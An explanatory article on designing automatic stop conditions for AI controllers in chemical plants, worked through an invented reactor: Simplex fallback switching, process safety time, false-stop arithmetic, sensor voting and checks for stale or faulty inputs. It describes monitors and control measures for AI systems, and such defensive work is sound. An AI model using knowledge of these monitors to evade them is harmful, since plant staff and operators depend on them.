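# Automatic stop conditions for AI systems that control industrial processes

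## What is an AI controller in a plant, and what does stopping it mean?

An industrial control system measures what is happening in a plant and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep the process where its designers want it. Fixed formulas determine most of these adjustments, but in some plants a learned model now determines some of them. An AI controller is such a model, or an AI agent, whose outputs change the plant without a person approving each change. It may write set-points, the target values that the rest of the automation holds, or it may move the actuators (valves, pumps, drives) directly. The Japanese group ENEOS has run AI controllers in chemical production, and Google has run one in data-centre cooling.

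A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that takes control away from the AI controller when a specified signal appears. The trigger is that signal together with its threshold and time limit. Unlike an off switch, a stop condition has to hand control to something else, because a chemical reaction continues after its controller stops. Engineers have to decide beforehand what will take over.

### An example reactor

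In an invented example plant, liquid feed flows into a reactor and reacts there, giving off heat that coolant in a jacket around the vessel carries away. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C. It becomes dangerous at 110 °C because of thermal runaway, in which a hotter mixture reacts faster and releases still more heat, until the coolant cannot keep up.

The AI controller sets a coolant flow every 15 minutes, and a conventional feedback loop holds the flow at that value. A separate interlock cuts off the feed at 100 °C. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the controller commands. The reactor normally runs 20 °C below the interlock's limit, and danger begins 10 °C above it. A real reactor would have more valves, more thermometers and messier numbers.

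### The control layers, from the bottom up

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, other US agencies and counterparts in six other countries, sorts plant equipment by the Purdue model. This hierarchy runs from level 0 at the process to level 5 in the business network. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, which in the example are a thermometer, a flow meter and a coolant valve.

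Conventional control, the plant's ordinary non-AI automation, begins at level 1. Most of it consists of feedback loops. The coolant loop compares the measured flow with the set-point many times a minute and opens or closes the valve in proportion to the gap, adding a correction that grows for as long as the gap lasts. If the pressure in the coolant main drops, the loop opens the valve further and the flow recovers, so no higher level has to respond.

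Operators can choose the target flow, or set-point, from their screens at level 2. In many plants, supervisory optimisation software does this instead, writing set-points for the loops below it based on the process as a whole. An AI controller usually has this role too, as in the example reactor. This arrangement tolerates interruptions, because the loop keeps regulating the flow even if the AI controller sends nothing new.

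Under direct actuator control, there is no separate control loop to hold the flow steady if the model stops. Suppose the model set the valve position, say 40% open, instead of a target flow. If it then stopped sending commands, the valve would stay at 40% while the flow varied with the pressure in the main. The model would also have to act far more often, since it would be doing the loop's job as well as its own.

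Operators supervise the automation by watching trends and alarms, and they can replace or reject what the AI controller does (an override). How much they can catch depends on how much the AI controller may change. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can work out, from authority, what it may alter in the real world. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that the risk comes from the two combined, because the closer an AI system comes to direct control, the shorter the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence. CISA has a similar concern. Most of its examples of AI near the process detect faults or advise people, and it recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is the kind of control an AI controller exercises.

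### Control and protection

The safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and final valves or switches, and is designed to bring the process to a safe state when control has failed. In the example reactor, this system is the 100 °C interlock, which has a thermometer and a feed valve that it does not share with the AI controller.

IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, already separated control from protection in its first edition (IEC, 2003). It defined the "basic process control system" as the system that makes the process run in the desired manner and performs no function with a claimed safety integrity level. Those levels run from 1 to 4 and grade how reliably a protective function must work. The second edition, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016),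 replaced that text and again covers the whole protective chain from sensor to final element. A plant may also have other protection layers around the safety instrumented system, which IEC defined broadly enough to include a relief valve, the size of a vessel or an emergency plan, provided each works independently.

From this, Koelemij concludes that the optimiser must never also be the protector. An AI system may advise, coordinate and optimise, but it should be unable to alter shutdown logic, change trip settings or bypass a safeguard. The rule rests on the deliberately conservative assumption that every controller, human or machine, will eventually be wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, treats non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment separately from AI inside the safety function. The example reactor is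 an instance of the first case.

Even with an independent interlock set at 100 °C, the plant needs stop conditions that act earlier, while the process is still well inside its limits. This is partly because the plant loses production each time the interlock acts. It is also because engineers normally rate a protective function on the assumption that it will seldom have to act, so that an accident requires two failures, one in control and one in protection. In a note to its definitions, IEC says that where demands come more than once a year, it is normally appropriate to judge the function by the stricter criteria for continuous duty. An AI controller that drives the reactor to 100 °C every few months would therefore violate the assumption used to rate the interlock.

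### Four things that "stop" can mean

The mildest stop rejects one action. A check between the AI controller and the loop compares each proposed set-point with fixed limits and discards any that fails, such as a coolant flow of zero. The AI controller stays in control, and the previous set-point remains in force until the next action. In the example, that action is 15 minutes away, and a temperature rising faster than about 1.3 °C a minute would cover the 20 °C to the interlock before then.

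Freezing the last accepted output goes further, because the AI controller loses its authority and the last good set-point stays in place. This suits a brief interruption, such as a data link restarting, because the setting was presumably adequate a few minutes earlier. But the loop in the example holds the coolant flow steady, which does not guarantee a steady temperature. If a more concentrated feed arrives and the reaction gives off more heat, the loop keeps the flow at a value that is now too low, and the reactor warms up while every instrument on the coolant side reads normal.

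For anything longer, the plant needs to switch to the fallback, meaning the simpler controller, fixed setting or human operator that takes over from the AI controller. A second feedback loop could read the reactor temperature and adjust the flow set-point, less efficiently than the AI controller but in response to the right measurement. A fixed high coolant flow is cruder. It wastes energy and may chill the mixture so far that the reaction stalls and unreacted feed accumulates, which can release its heat later. Any fallback should start from the present flow so that the valve does not jump at the transfer. People who rarely run the reactor by hand get worse at it, and CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks of relying on AI.

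Shutting the process down is a separate decision from stopping the AI controller. In the example, it means closing the feed and letting the reaction die away. Engineers call an automatic protective shutdown a trip. A plant can take authority away from its AI controller and then run on the fallback for weeks without a trip. CISA asks for this kind of arrangement, with failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control and thresholds for doing so, but it leaves the threshold values to the plant.

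Whichever stop the plant uses, the process has to end up in a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or held at an acceptable level. IEC adds in a note to its definition that some safe states last only while something continuously controls the process, and that the process may have to pass through intermediate safe states on the way. In the example reactor, the vessel still holds reacting material after the feed valve closes, so coolant has to keep flowing, and switching everything off at once would be one of the worst available responses.

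### Stop categories, and why cutting power is only one of them

Machine builders have a more formal vocabulary. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives in a line each:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately. The stop is uncontrolled.
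- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting power doesn't require working software, but it gives up control of how the machine comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Heavy machinery may coast after power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the zone until it has stopped.

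An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment, according to the passage of the standard reproduced in the motor maker JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*. A category 2 stop can still protect workers in some cases. The US workplace-safety agency OSHA describes robots that stand still under power, in a category 2 stop, after a worker has entered their space. Sensors keep monitoring the space, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. Leaving the power on appears to be acceptable there because a harder stop is ready as a backup. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* is therefore a little too strict when it reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and rules it out for danger.

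The stop categories apply to the machines in a chemical plant but only partly to the plant as a whole. In an emergency, the example reactor needs a category 0 stop of its feed pump, but the same stop on the coolant pump would remove the cooling. No category describes a handover to the fallback, in which all the pumps keep running and only the source of the set-point changes.

### Why an AI controller needs stop conditions of its own

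Conventional controllers also fail, and plants have alarms for dead sensors, broken cables and crashed computers. These alarms can detect that an AI controller has stopped working, but they are much less useful when it is still running on wrong information.

A learned model returns a number for almost any input in the right format. Suppose the thermometer that supplies the AI controller sticks at 80 °C while the reactor warms. The model then computes a coolant flow that would suit a reactor at 80 °C. Koelemij describes this as a decision that is internally logical and physically unsafe, and he concedes that conventional control also depends on a digital picture of the process. A simple temperature loop would also act on the false reading. But he says engineers can usually see what a conventional loop depends on, whereas an AI system may interpret many signals at once and less transparently.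 That seems right, though he argues from engineering principle and reports no failure rates.

An AI controller can also give a wrong answer when its inputs are accurate. ISO/IEC warn that a model will be incorrect if its training data miss important cases, and that further training on everyday data can push it away from rare but real behaviour. For example, if a reactor runs near 80 °C nearly all the time, a model trained on its records has little data from 95 °C, where a poor choice of coolant flow matters most. CISA describes the made-up answers of large language models as "plausible, but false" and says these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. A numerical model can make a similar error by choosing a coolant flow that looks ordinary but is too low.

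None of this produces an error message, because the computer is running, the network is up and the output is within its limits. Accuracy can also decay slowly as equipment and raw materials change, which CISA calls model drift. A stop condition therefore cannot depend on the AI controller to report its own failure. It has to test something outside the model, such as the age of a measurement or the response of a valve. The protective measures that ISO/IEC list for AI systems include detection mechanisms for switching, as well as supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, and stop conditions combine the two.

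Speed is also a concern. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Even the slow AI controller in the example makes 32 changes in an eight-hour shift, and the operator has other equipment to watch. A model that moved the valve once a second would make 28,800 changes, too many for anyone to review one at a time.

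Each added stop condition is also one more way to interrupt a healthy plant. The five main triggers earn their place by testing different things:

| Trigger | Question it answers | In the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, stale or unfamiliar inputs | Do the data describe the plant as it is now, in a condition the model has learned? | The temperature reading has not moved for an hour |
| Version mismatch | Is this the model and configuration that engineers tested for this plant? | The model predates the new coolant pump |
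| Frequent operator overrides | Do the people running the process keep correcting the AI controller? | Operators raise the coolant flow by hand several times in a shift |
| Failed, bypassed or tripped interlock | Is the independent protection available, and has it had to act? | A technician has disabled the 100 °C feed cut-off for a test |
| Unconfirmed command | Did the last command change the valve and the process? | The flow set-point rises and the measured flow does not |

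## How early must a stop act, and how many false stops can a plant accept?

A trigger can detect the right fault and still act too late. The time available is the process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if no protection acts. A stop has to fit inside that period with something to spare:

> detection time + switching time + process response time + margin < process safety time

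Detection lasts until the trigger reaches its threshold and time limit. Switching is the transfer to the fallback. The process response is the time the fallback then takes to halt the dangerous trend, which can be long because a large vessel of liquid heats and cools slowly.

### Losing the coolant in the example reactor

Suppose the AI controller sends a faulty set-point that shuts off almost all the coolant, and no limit check rejects it. The reactor warms from 80 °C at 2 °C a minute. It reaches the interlock's limit of 100 °C after 10 minutes and the danger point of 110 °C after 15, so the process safety time is 15 minutes. The constant rate is a simplification, and a real runaway would leave less time.

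The plant has a stop condition that acts when the measured coolant flow stays below a minimum for 3 minutes. Switching to the fallback, a fixed high flow, takes 1 minute. The cold coolant then needs 4 minutes to fill the jacket and end the temperature rise. The temperature peaks after 8 minutes in total, at 96 °C, which is below the interlock temperature.

If the plant has no such trigger and checks the flow only when the AI controller's next set-point is due, a fault that comes just after an action takes 15 minutes to detect, and the whole sequence takes 20. The reactor is at 110 °C when the check runs, and at the same rate of heating it would reach 120 °C before the coolant took effect. The interlock should have cut off the feed ten minutes earlier, so the likely result is a trip rather than an accident, but the interlock is by then the only protection left.

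The same sum gives the longest timeout the plant could choose. Switching and response together take 5 minutes, so a 5-minute timeout would leave no margin before the interlock's limit, and a 10-minute timeout would leave none before the danger point.

### Where the clock starts

These figures hold only if everyone measures time from the same moment, and engineers often don't. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, works through a similar loss of cooling in his podcast. After a coolant pump fails, the flow takes time to die away, and the vessel and the metal sleeve around the thermometer take time to warm, before a temperature trip can act. In the example reactor, the interlock's thermometer reads 100 °C only after 10 of the 15 minutes have passed, which leaves the interlock 5 minutes to work.

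As of January 2025, the committee planned to call those last minutes the "maximum equipment response time". PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine, splits the interval at the same point, into the time to trip and the available response time. But some engineers already use "process safety time" for the shorter period, so the term could mean either 15 minutes or 5 minutes in a plant's documents.

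The end of the period can also depend on the definition. In the general standard IEC 61508-4, as Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* reproduces it, the period ends when the protective action has to be complete. If the action is opening the coolant valve, the period ends 11 minutes after the fault, since the coolant needs 4 more minutes to take effect. Subtracting the 4-minute response from those 11 minutes would count it twice, while starting from 15 minutes and leaving it out would overestimate the available time by 4 minutes.

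A stop also has more time to work if its trigger measures something close to the cause of the fault. A flow meter shows the missing coolant almost at once, whereas a temperature trigger set at 90 °C cannot act for the first 5 minutes, and a faster valve could not make up for that delay.

### How much margin is enough?

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, says in its definition *Process Safety Time* that protection should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. For the reactor, the worst case might be a concentrated feed that doubles the heating rate to 4 °C a minute. The stop that limited the peak to 96 °C would then let the temperature reach 112 °C.

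Many engineers use a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The example stop takes 8 minutes out of 15, so it narrowly fails. Marszal rejects the rule and says the protection only has to be faster than the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, says the margin allows for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and deposits cover sensors. The margin has to last until technicians restore it. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is one protective action of a safety instrumented system. Dearden counts its response time from the trip point.)

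Dearden calculates that the half-time rule allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years, which he thinks is high for most equipment. He suggests 2% a year for sensors and valves in clean service and 0.5% for electronics, but he offers these figures only because he has no better ones. If fouling slowed the reactor's 4-minute coolant response by 7% a year, the response would take 8 minutes after a decade. The temperature would otherwise peak at 104 °C, but the interlock would act first. At 2% a year, the peak would be about 98 °C.

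Dearden's approach seems better because technicians can time the response at each test and see whether the margin is shrinking. In the example plant, though, the feed is probably a bigger concern than the valves, because doubling the heating rate does more harm than ten years of wear.

Kenexis normally specifies 10 seconds for the equipment alone: 1 for the sensor, 1 for the logic and 8 for the valve, which closes at roughly an inch a second. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds. These times hardly matter in a slow reactor with a 3-minute timeout, but where the process safety time is 20 seconds, they determine whether the protection works.

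### The Simplex architecture

The example stop transfers control from a capable controller that nobody can fully verify to a simpler one that engineers can verify. Computer scientists call this design the Simplex architecture. They developed it with factories in mind, and it was meant to make changes to control code safe to try. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found better set-points on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install them because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down.

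Lui Sha gave the idea its general form in 2001, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A high-performance controller normally runs the process, a high-assurance controller serves as the fallback, and a monitor with a switch selects between them. Engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the switch. Purdue University lecture slides, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight software pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older one based on the 747.

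This suits AI controllers well because a learned model is very hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the layer that keeps such systems safe while they run, with thresholds calibrated by testing. The paper is a research agenda and reports no results. The wider field is called runtime assurance, and it also includes methods that adjust an unsafe command without replacing the controller.

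### Safe is not the same as recoverable

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A car moving at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, calls this an inevitable collision state.

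A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on. *Certified Control* (2021), on autonomous vehicles, describes the standard Simplex rule, which is to switch at the boundary of the recoverable region rather than the safe region. In the example reactor, 105 °C is still below the danger point, but switching and coolant response take 5 minutes. If the switch begins at 105 °C and the temperature rises 2 °C a minute, the reactor reaches 115 °C. The switch has to begin before 100 °C to keep the reactor below 110 °C, and before 90 °C to avoid reaching the interlock.

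The monitor must also allow for the time between readings. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the interval between checks. A monitor that reads the temperature once a minute should therefore switch at 88 °C. One that reads it every 15 minutes would have to switch at 60 °C, which is colder than the reactor normally runs, so the AI controller could never be in control.

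A fixed trigger temperature is correct for only one heating rate. At 4 °C a minute, the 5-minute delay adds 20 °C, and the two limits fall to 90 °C and 80 °C. Since 80 °C is the normal operating temperature, no fixed trigger could then keep the reactor away from the interlock. A better monitor would also use the heating rate, and switch when the current temperature plus five minutes' rise at the current rate reaches 100 °C. According to the 2021 survey, a forecast adapts to changing conditions more easily than a fixed boundary, but it depends on an accurate model of the recovery and becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it extends.

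Simplex has a more basic limit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the coolant pump itself fails, a fallback that commands more coolant will not work at any temperature, and the interlock must close the feed. The switching boundary is also hard to find. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching logic is limited by how well designers have characterised the region from which the fallback can recover. In a real plant, that region presumably shifts as pipes foul and feeds change, so a threshold set during commissioning tests may later be wrong.

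One variant does not need a fallback that has been verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace that verification, and apply the method to groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. The method is useful when the only good fallback is itself a neural network. There is little reason to use it for the example reactor, which can fall back on a fixed coolant flow that is easier to check.

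### When to hand control back

Suppose the monitor returns control to the AI controller as soon as the temperature drops below 90 °C. If the cause of the bad set-point is still there, the reactor heats up again, the monitor switches again, and the valve swings back and forth. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort note in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) that rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller alone would keep it stable. The standard remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in charge before the next switch.

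*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time in this way, so that the system settles under the fallback before the capable controller returns. The 2021 survey also describes latched designs, which stay on the fallback until a separate release condition holds, such as a person's approval. For the reactor, a sensible release condition would require the temperature to stay near 80 °C for an hour and an engineer to have found the cause. A slow return makes the plant lose more efficiency with each false stop.

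### How false stops add up

Suppose the AI controller reads 40 inputs, and a missing value on any of them stops it. If each input drops out harmlessly twice a year, the plant has 40 × 2 = 80 false stops a year, or one every four or five days, even though each instrument seems reliable on its own. To keep the total down to four a year, each input could cause only one false stop in ten years. Eighty is an upper limit, because a network fault that blanks all the inputs at once causes only one stop.

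The effect of 80 false stops a year depends on what they stop. If each one switches the reactor to its fallback for two hours, the AI controller is out of action for 160 hours, less than 2% of the year. If each one trips the process and restarting takes 12 hours, the plant loses 960 hours, or 40 days. Both durations are assumptions, but the difference between them explains why the same trigger can be acceptable for stopping an AI controller and unacceptable for shutting down a plant.

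Waiting for a signal to persist is a simple way to remove many false stops. Suppose an input sends one reading a minute and one reading in a thousand goes missing at random, which makes about 526 gaps a year from this input alone. If the trigger requires three missing readings in a row, the chance of a false stop at any given minute falls to one in a billion, or less than one false stop in a thousand years. But real gaps cluster, because a loose cable or a restarting server loses many readings together, so an input can still cause two false stops a year despite a 3-minute timeout.

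Waiting for a condition to persist before stopping uses up process safety time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile networks, notes that any monitor's lag counts towards the delay that the switch must tolerate, and that tuning the monitor for fewer false alarms uses up some of the same time. In the reactor, lengthening the timeout from 3 minutes to 5 would ignore more harmless gaps but also use up the whole margin before the interlock. Triggers that count events, such as operator overrides, need sequential tests, which update the evidence after every event.

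### What voting between sensors can do

Extra sensors can reduce false stops without a longer wait. The thermometer behind the 100 °C interlock can stick at a normal reading, which is dangerous, or read too high and trip a healthy process, which is only a nuisance. The calculation uses assumed rates of λ = 0.02 dangerous failures and s = 0.1 false high readings per thermometer per year. Technicians test the thermometers once a year (T = 1) and repair a false high reading within r = 0.01 years, a little under four days.

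The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's work, give the usual model, in which a device with a constant failure rate λ still works after time t with probability e^(−λt). The probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. Its average over the year, λT/2, is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the thermometer has already failed when it is needed. For one thermometer that is 0.01, and false trips occur at the rate s, once in ten years.

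In one-out-of-two voting, either of two thermometers can trip the process. Protection fails only if both have failed. The probability of this is (λt)² at time t and λ²T²/3 on average, or 0.00013. Squaring the single sensor's average of 0.01 would give 0.0001, which is too low because the probability of having failed is highest for both thermometers at the same time, just before the test. But either thermometer can also cause a false trip, so the false-trip rate doubles to 2s, or once in five years.

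In two-out-of-three voting, two of three thermometers have to agree to trigger a stop. Protection fails if any two have failed. There are three such pairs, so the average probability of failure is λ²T², or 0.0004, which is three times the one-out-of-two figure. A false trip happens when one of the three thermometers wrongly reads high, at a rate of 3s, and one of the other two does the same before the first is repaired, with a probability of 2sr. The false-trip rate is therefore 6s²r, or 0.0006 a year.

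All this assumes that the thermometers fail independently. But a deposit on a shared metal sleeve affects all three thermometers inside it, and a technician who calibrates one wrongly will probably make the same mistake on the others. Engineers usually allow for this by assigning a fraction of failures, β, to causes that disable every sensor at once. These common-cause failures add βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand and βs to the rate of false trips. The other failures stay in the formulas above, with their rates multiplied by 1 − β. The table uses an assumed β of 10%.

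| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 10% common cause | False trips a year, independent | False trips a year, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.0105 |

Common causes matter more than almost everything else. If failures are independent, a second thermometer makes protection 75 times more reliable, but if one failure in ten is shared, it makes protection only about nine times more reliable. Shared failures also raise the false-trip rate for two-out-of-three voting from once in 1,700 years to once in 95. That is still far better than one sensor, which is why this arrangement appeals where trips are expensive. Adding more identical thermometers would barely help, so the plant would do better to separate the ones it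 has or use different types.

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, took the second approach in a thesis project with Volvo. They built an emergency stop with two channels on different kinds of processor, either of which can stop the machine. They estimated a score of 80 for its defences against failures with a common cause, and the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 requires at least 65. The score rates the design's precautions and does not measure what share of failures would affect both channels.

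Sha and colleagues warned in 1995 that running copies of the same software and taking a majority vote does not protect against design errors. Three copies of the same AI model will compute the same wrong coolant flow from the same inputs, so the vote will not catch the error.

How often an interlock fails to act depends on both its probability of failure on demand and how often a demand occurs. If the reactor reaches 100 °C once every two years from all causes, including the AI controller, a single thermometer with a failure probability of 0.01 would let the temperature past the interlock about once in 200 years. With two-out-of-three voting, and allowing for common-cause failures, this would happen about once in 1,500 years. The complete interlock would fail more often than either figure because the logic and the feed valve can also fail.

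Voting would also reduce false stops from the AI controller's 40 inputs. With two false signals a year from each sensor and the same repair time, tripling every input would cut false stops from 80 a year to about 10, or to about 16 if 10% of the false signals have a common cause. But the plant would have to buy and maintain 80 more sensors. Most plants would probably decide that some of the inputs do not need to trigger a stop.

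### Is stopping always the cautious choice?

A false stop loses production, but a missed one can kill people, so there is a case for stopping whenever in doubt. Stopping is worthwhile, however, only when the probability of real danger multiplied by the cost of a missed stop exceeds the probability of a false alarm multiplied by the cost of a false stop. If an explosion costs $50 million and an unnecessary handover to the fallback costs $2,000, a handover is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above about one in 25,000. If an unnecessary trip costs $200,000, a trip is worthwhile only when that chance is above about one in 250. A plant should therefore tolerate a great many needless handovers but far fewer needless trips.

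But this counts only the money a false stop costs. Tripping and restarting a process also has its own hazards. Even a handover to the fixed high coolant flow can leave unreacted feed in the example reactor, and 80 unnecessary handovers a year might well be more dangerous than one of the faults they guard against.

False stops also reduce trust, and the best-documented case comes from aviation. Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to the 2021 survey, its designers ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection. According to the survey, this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

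The same thing could happen in a control room. Suppose operators grow tired of false stops and disable a trigger 10% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is then at least 0.1, ten times that of a single thermometer with no backup, and voting between sensors cannot bring it below 0.1. With 80 false stops and one real one a year, operators who assumed that nothing was wrong would be right 80 times out of 81. One pilot's remark is weak evidence of how chemical operators behave, but the incentive is much the same.

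False alarms do less harm when there is an easy alternative. The survey's example is a lift door that reopens when nobody is there. Failing to detect a person in the doorway would be much worse, and the passenger can nearly always take the stairs. Moving a slow reactor onto a good fallback is closer to the lift example, while tripping the whole plant is closer to the fighter example.

The designers of Auto GCAS also defined a false stop before the system had made any. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover, and did not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began later than that. A plant could do something similar by replaying recorded upsets and asking operators when they would have stepped in. If they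 chose 92 °C for the example reactor, they would consider every stop at 88 °C a nuisance. Raising the trigger to 92 °C would let the reactor reach the interlock, so the plant would first have to make the switching or the coolant response faster.

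## What should happen when inputs are missing, stale or unlike the training data?

The AI controller in the example reactor reads 40 inputs. Each reading passes through a transmitter, a cable, a network and usually a database before it reaches the model, and a fault at any point can make the value missing, old or wrong. Conventional control has standard checks for most of these faults. An AI controller needs these checks even more, because a learned model cannot compute anything without a number for every input. Software will therefore supply a number even when there is no measurement.

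### No value, or an old one

Many plants pass readings between computers using OPC, a family of standards that lets equipment from different makers exchange data. An OPC reading has a value, a timestamp and a quality flag, which can be good, uncertain or bad. The simplest check accepts the value only if the flag is good, but a database query or spreadsheet export can easily copy the values and drop the flags. The flag also covers only the faults that the equipment can detect in itself, so a thermometer stuck at 80 °C still sends its readings with a good flag.

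The timestamp shows how old a reading is. If the reactor is warming at 2 °C a minute, a temperature reading is 6 °C too low after 3 minutes and 30 °C too low after 15. The age is only correct if the timestamp comes from the device that took the measurement. An hour-old value can look new if a server adds its own timestamp when forwarding it, or if the measuring device's clock runs fast.

An old timestamp can be harmless. To save network traffic, many systems send a new value only when the measurement has changed by a set amount, so a temperature from 20 minutes ago may mean that the reactor is steady or that the connection has failed. The plant needs a separate signal to tell which.

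### Heartbeats and watchdogs

That signal is a heartbeat, usually a counter that goes up by one every few seconds while the sender is running. A watchdog timer at the receiver restarts its countdown whenever the counter changes, and acts if the countdown reaches zero. The AI controller's computer should check a heartbeat from the data server, and the conventional controller should check one from the AI controller. A crashed computer can't hand over control, so the watchdog that does this has to run somewhere else. With a count every 10 seconds and a 30-second countdown, the watchdog uses half a minute of the reactor's 15-minute process safety time.

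If a separate program advances the heartbeat counter, the heartbeat can continue after the model has hung. A better design advances the counter only when the model has read fresh inputs and finished a calculation. The example AI controller changes the flow every 15 minutes, but it could compute a result every 10 seconds and send only one in 90.

Too much data on a network can stop controllers from communicating as effectively as a cut cable. On 19 August 2006, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama manually shut down the reactor after two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, tripped. According to the regulator's notice, quoted by the security site OODA Loop, the controllers of the pump drives had stopped responding, and a controller in the water-treatment system had failed at the same time. The Register (2007) reported that the water-treatment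 controller appeared to have flooded the plant network with data.

An AI controller would share the weakness seen at Browns Ferry, although no AI was involved there. One malfunctioning device could cut off its inputs, its heartbeat and the operators' screens at the same time. The watchdog should be able to start the fallback without using the network, which it can do if it runs in the controller that moves the coolant valve.

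### Electrical signals outside the measuring range

Many sensors send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). If the reactor thermometer covers 0 to 200 °C, each milliamp above 4 stands for 12.5 °C, so 80 °C is sent as 10.4 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a broken wire, which carries no current, can be distinguished from the lowest reading. Software that extended the scale below 4 mA would report a broken wire as −50 °C.

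NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, standardised fault signals in its recommendation NE 43. Measurements may use the range from 3.8 to 20.5 mA, according to Electrical Volt's *what is namur ne 43* (2022), so a temperature slightly outside the calibrated range can still be read. A Texas Instruments chip datasheet (2023) gives the fault levels as below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA. The equipment maker Beckhoff explains in *NAMUR basic information* that a current outside the NE 43 limits is not a valid measurement and counts as failure information.

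A common standard was necessary because manufacturers had chosen different currents to signal a fault. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, says some transmitters use 3.75 mA and others 3.6 mA or less. A control system that recognises faults only below 3.6 mA would read 3.75 mA as about −3 °C. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announced a new edition with a safety margin for detecting the signal and rules for how devices behave during start-up. The start-up rules seem particularly useful for AI controllers, because a restarting transmitter could otherwise send a plausible current before it has measured anything.

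Engineers can usually configure a transmitter to signal a fault with either a low or a high current. The choice matters if the control system misses the fault. If the coolant flow meter fails high, the loop closes the valve to reduce the apparent excess flow, which is dangerous. If it fails low, the loop opens the valve and wastes coolant. The flow meter should therefore fail low and the reactor thermometer should fail high, so that a missed fault leads to too much cooling rather than too little.

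### Frozen values and impossible jumps

A healthy sensor's reading normally fluctuates slightly, so software can flag one that has not changed for a set time. This check targets faults like the stuck tank gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot, which exploded in 2005. The check is hard to make fast because a healthy sensor's reading can also stay the same by chance. Suppose the reactor thermometer reads in steps of 0.1 °C and, when healthy, shows the same value as a minute earlier half the time. Its reading would then stay the same for ten minutes about five times a week. Each extra minute halves that rate, so a 20-minute limit would cause a false alarm about once in four years, but a reactor that loses its coolant reaches the danger point in 15 minutes.

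Finer resolution lets the check detect a frozen thermometer sooner. With steps of 0.01 °C, the value might repeat only one minute in twenty, and five unchanged minutes would occur by chance about once in six years. But the check must receive these small changes, and a data system that suppresses them to save traffic will make a working thermometer look frozen.

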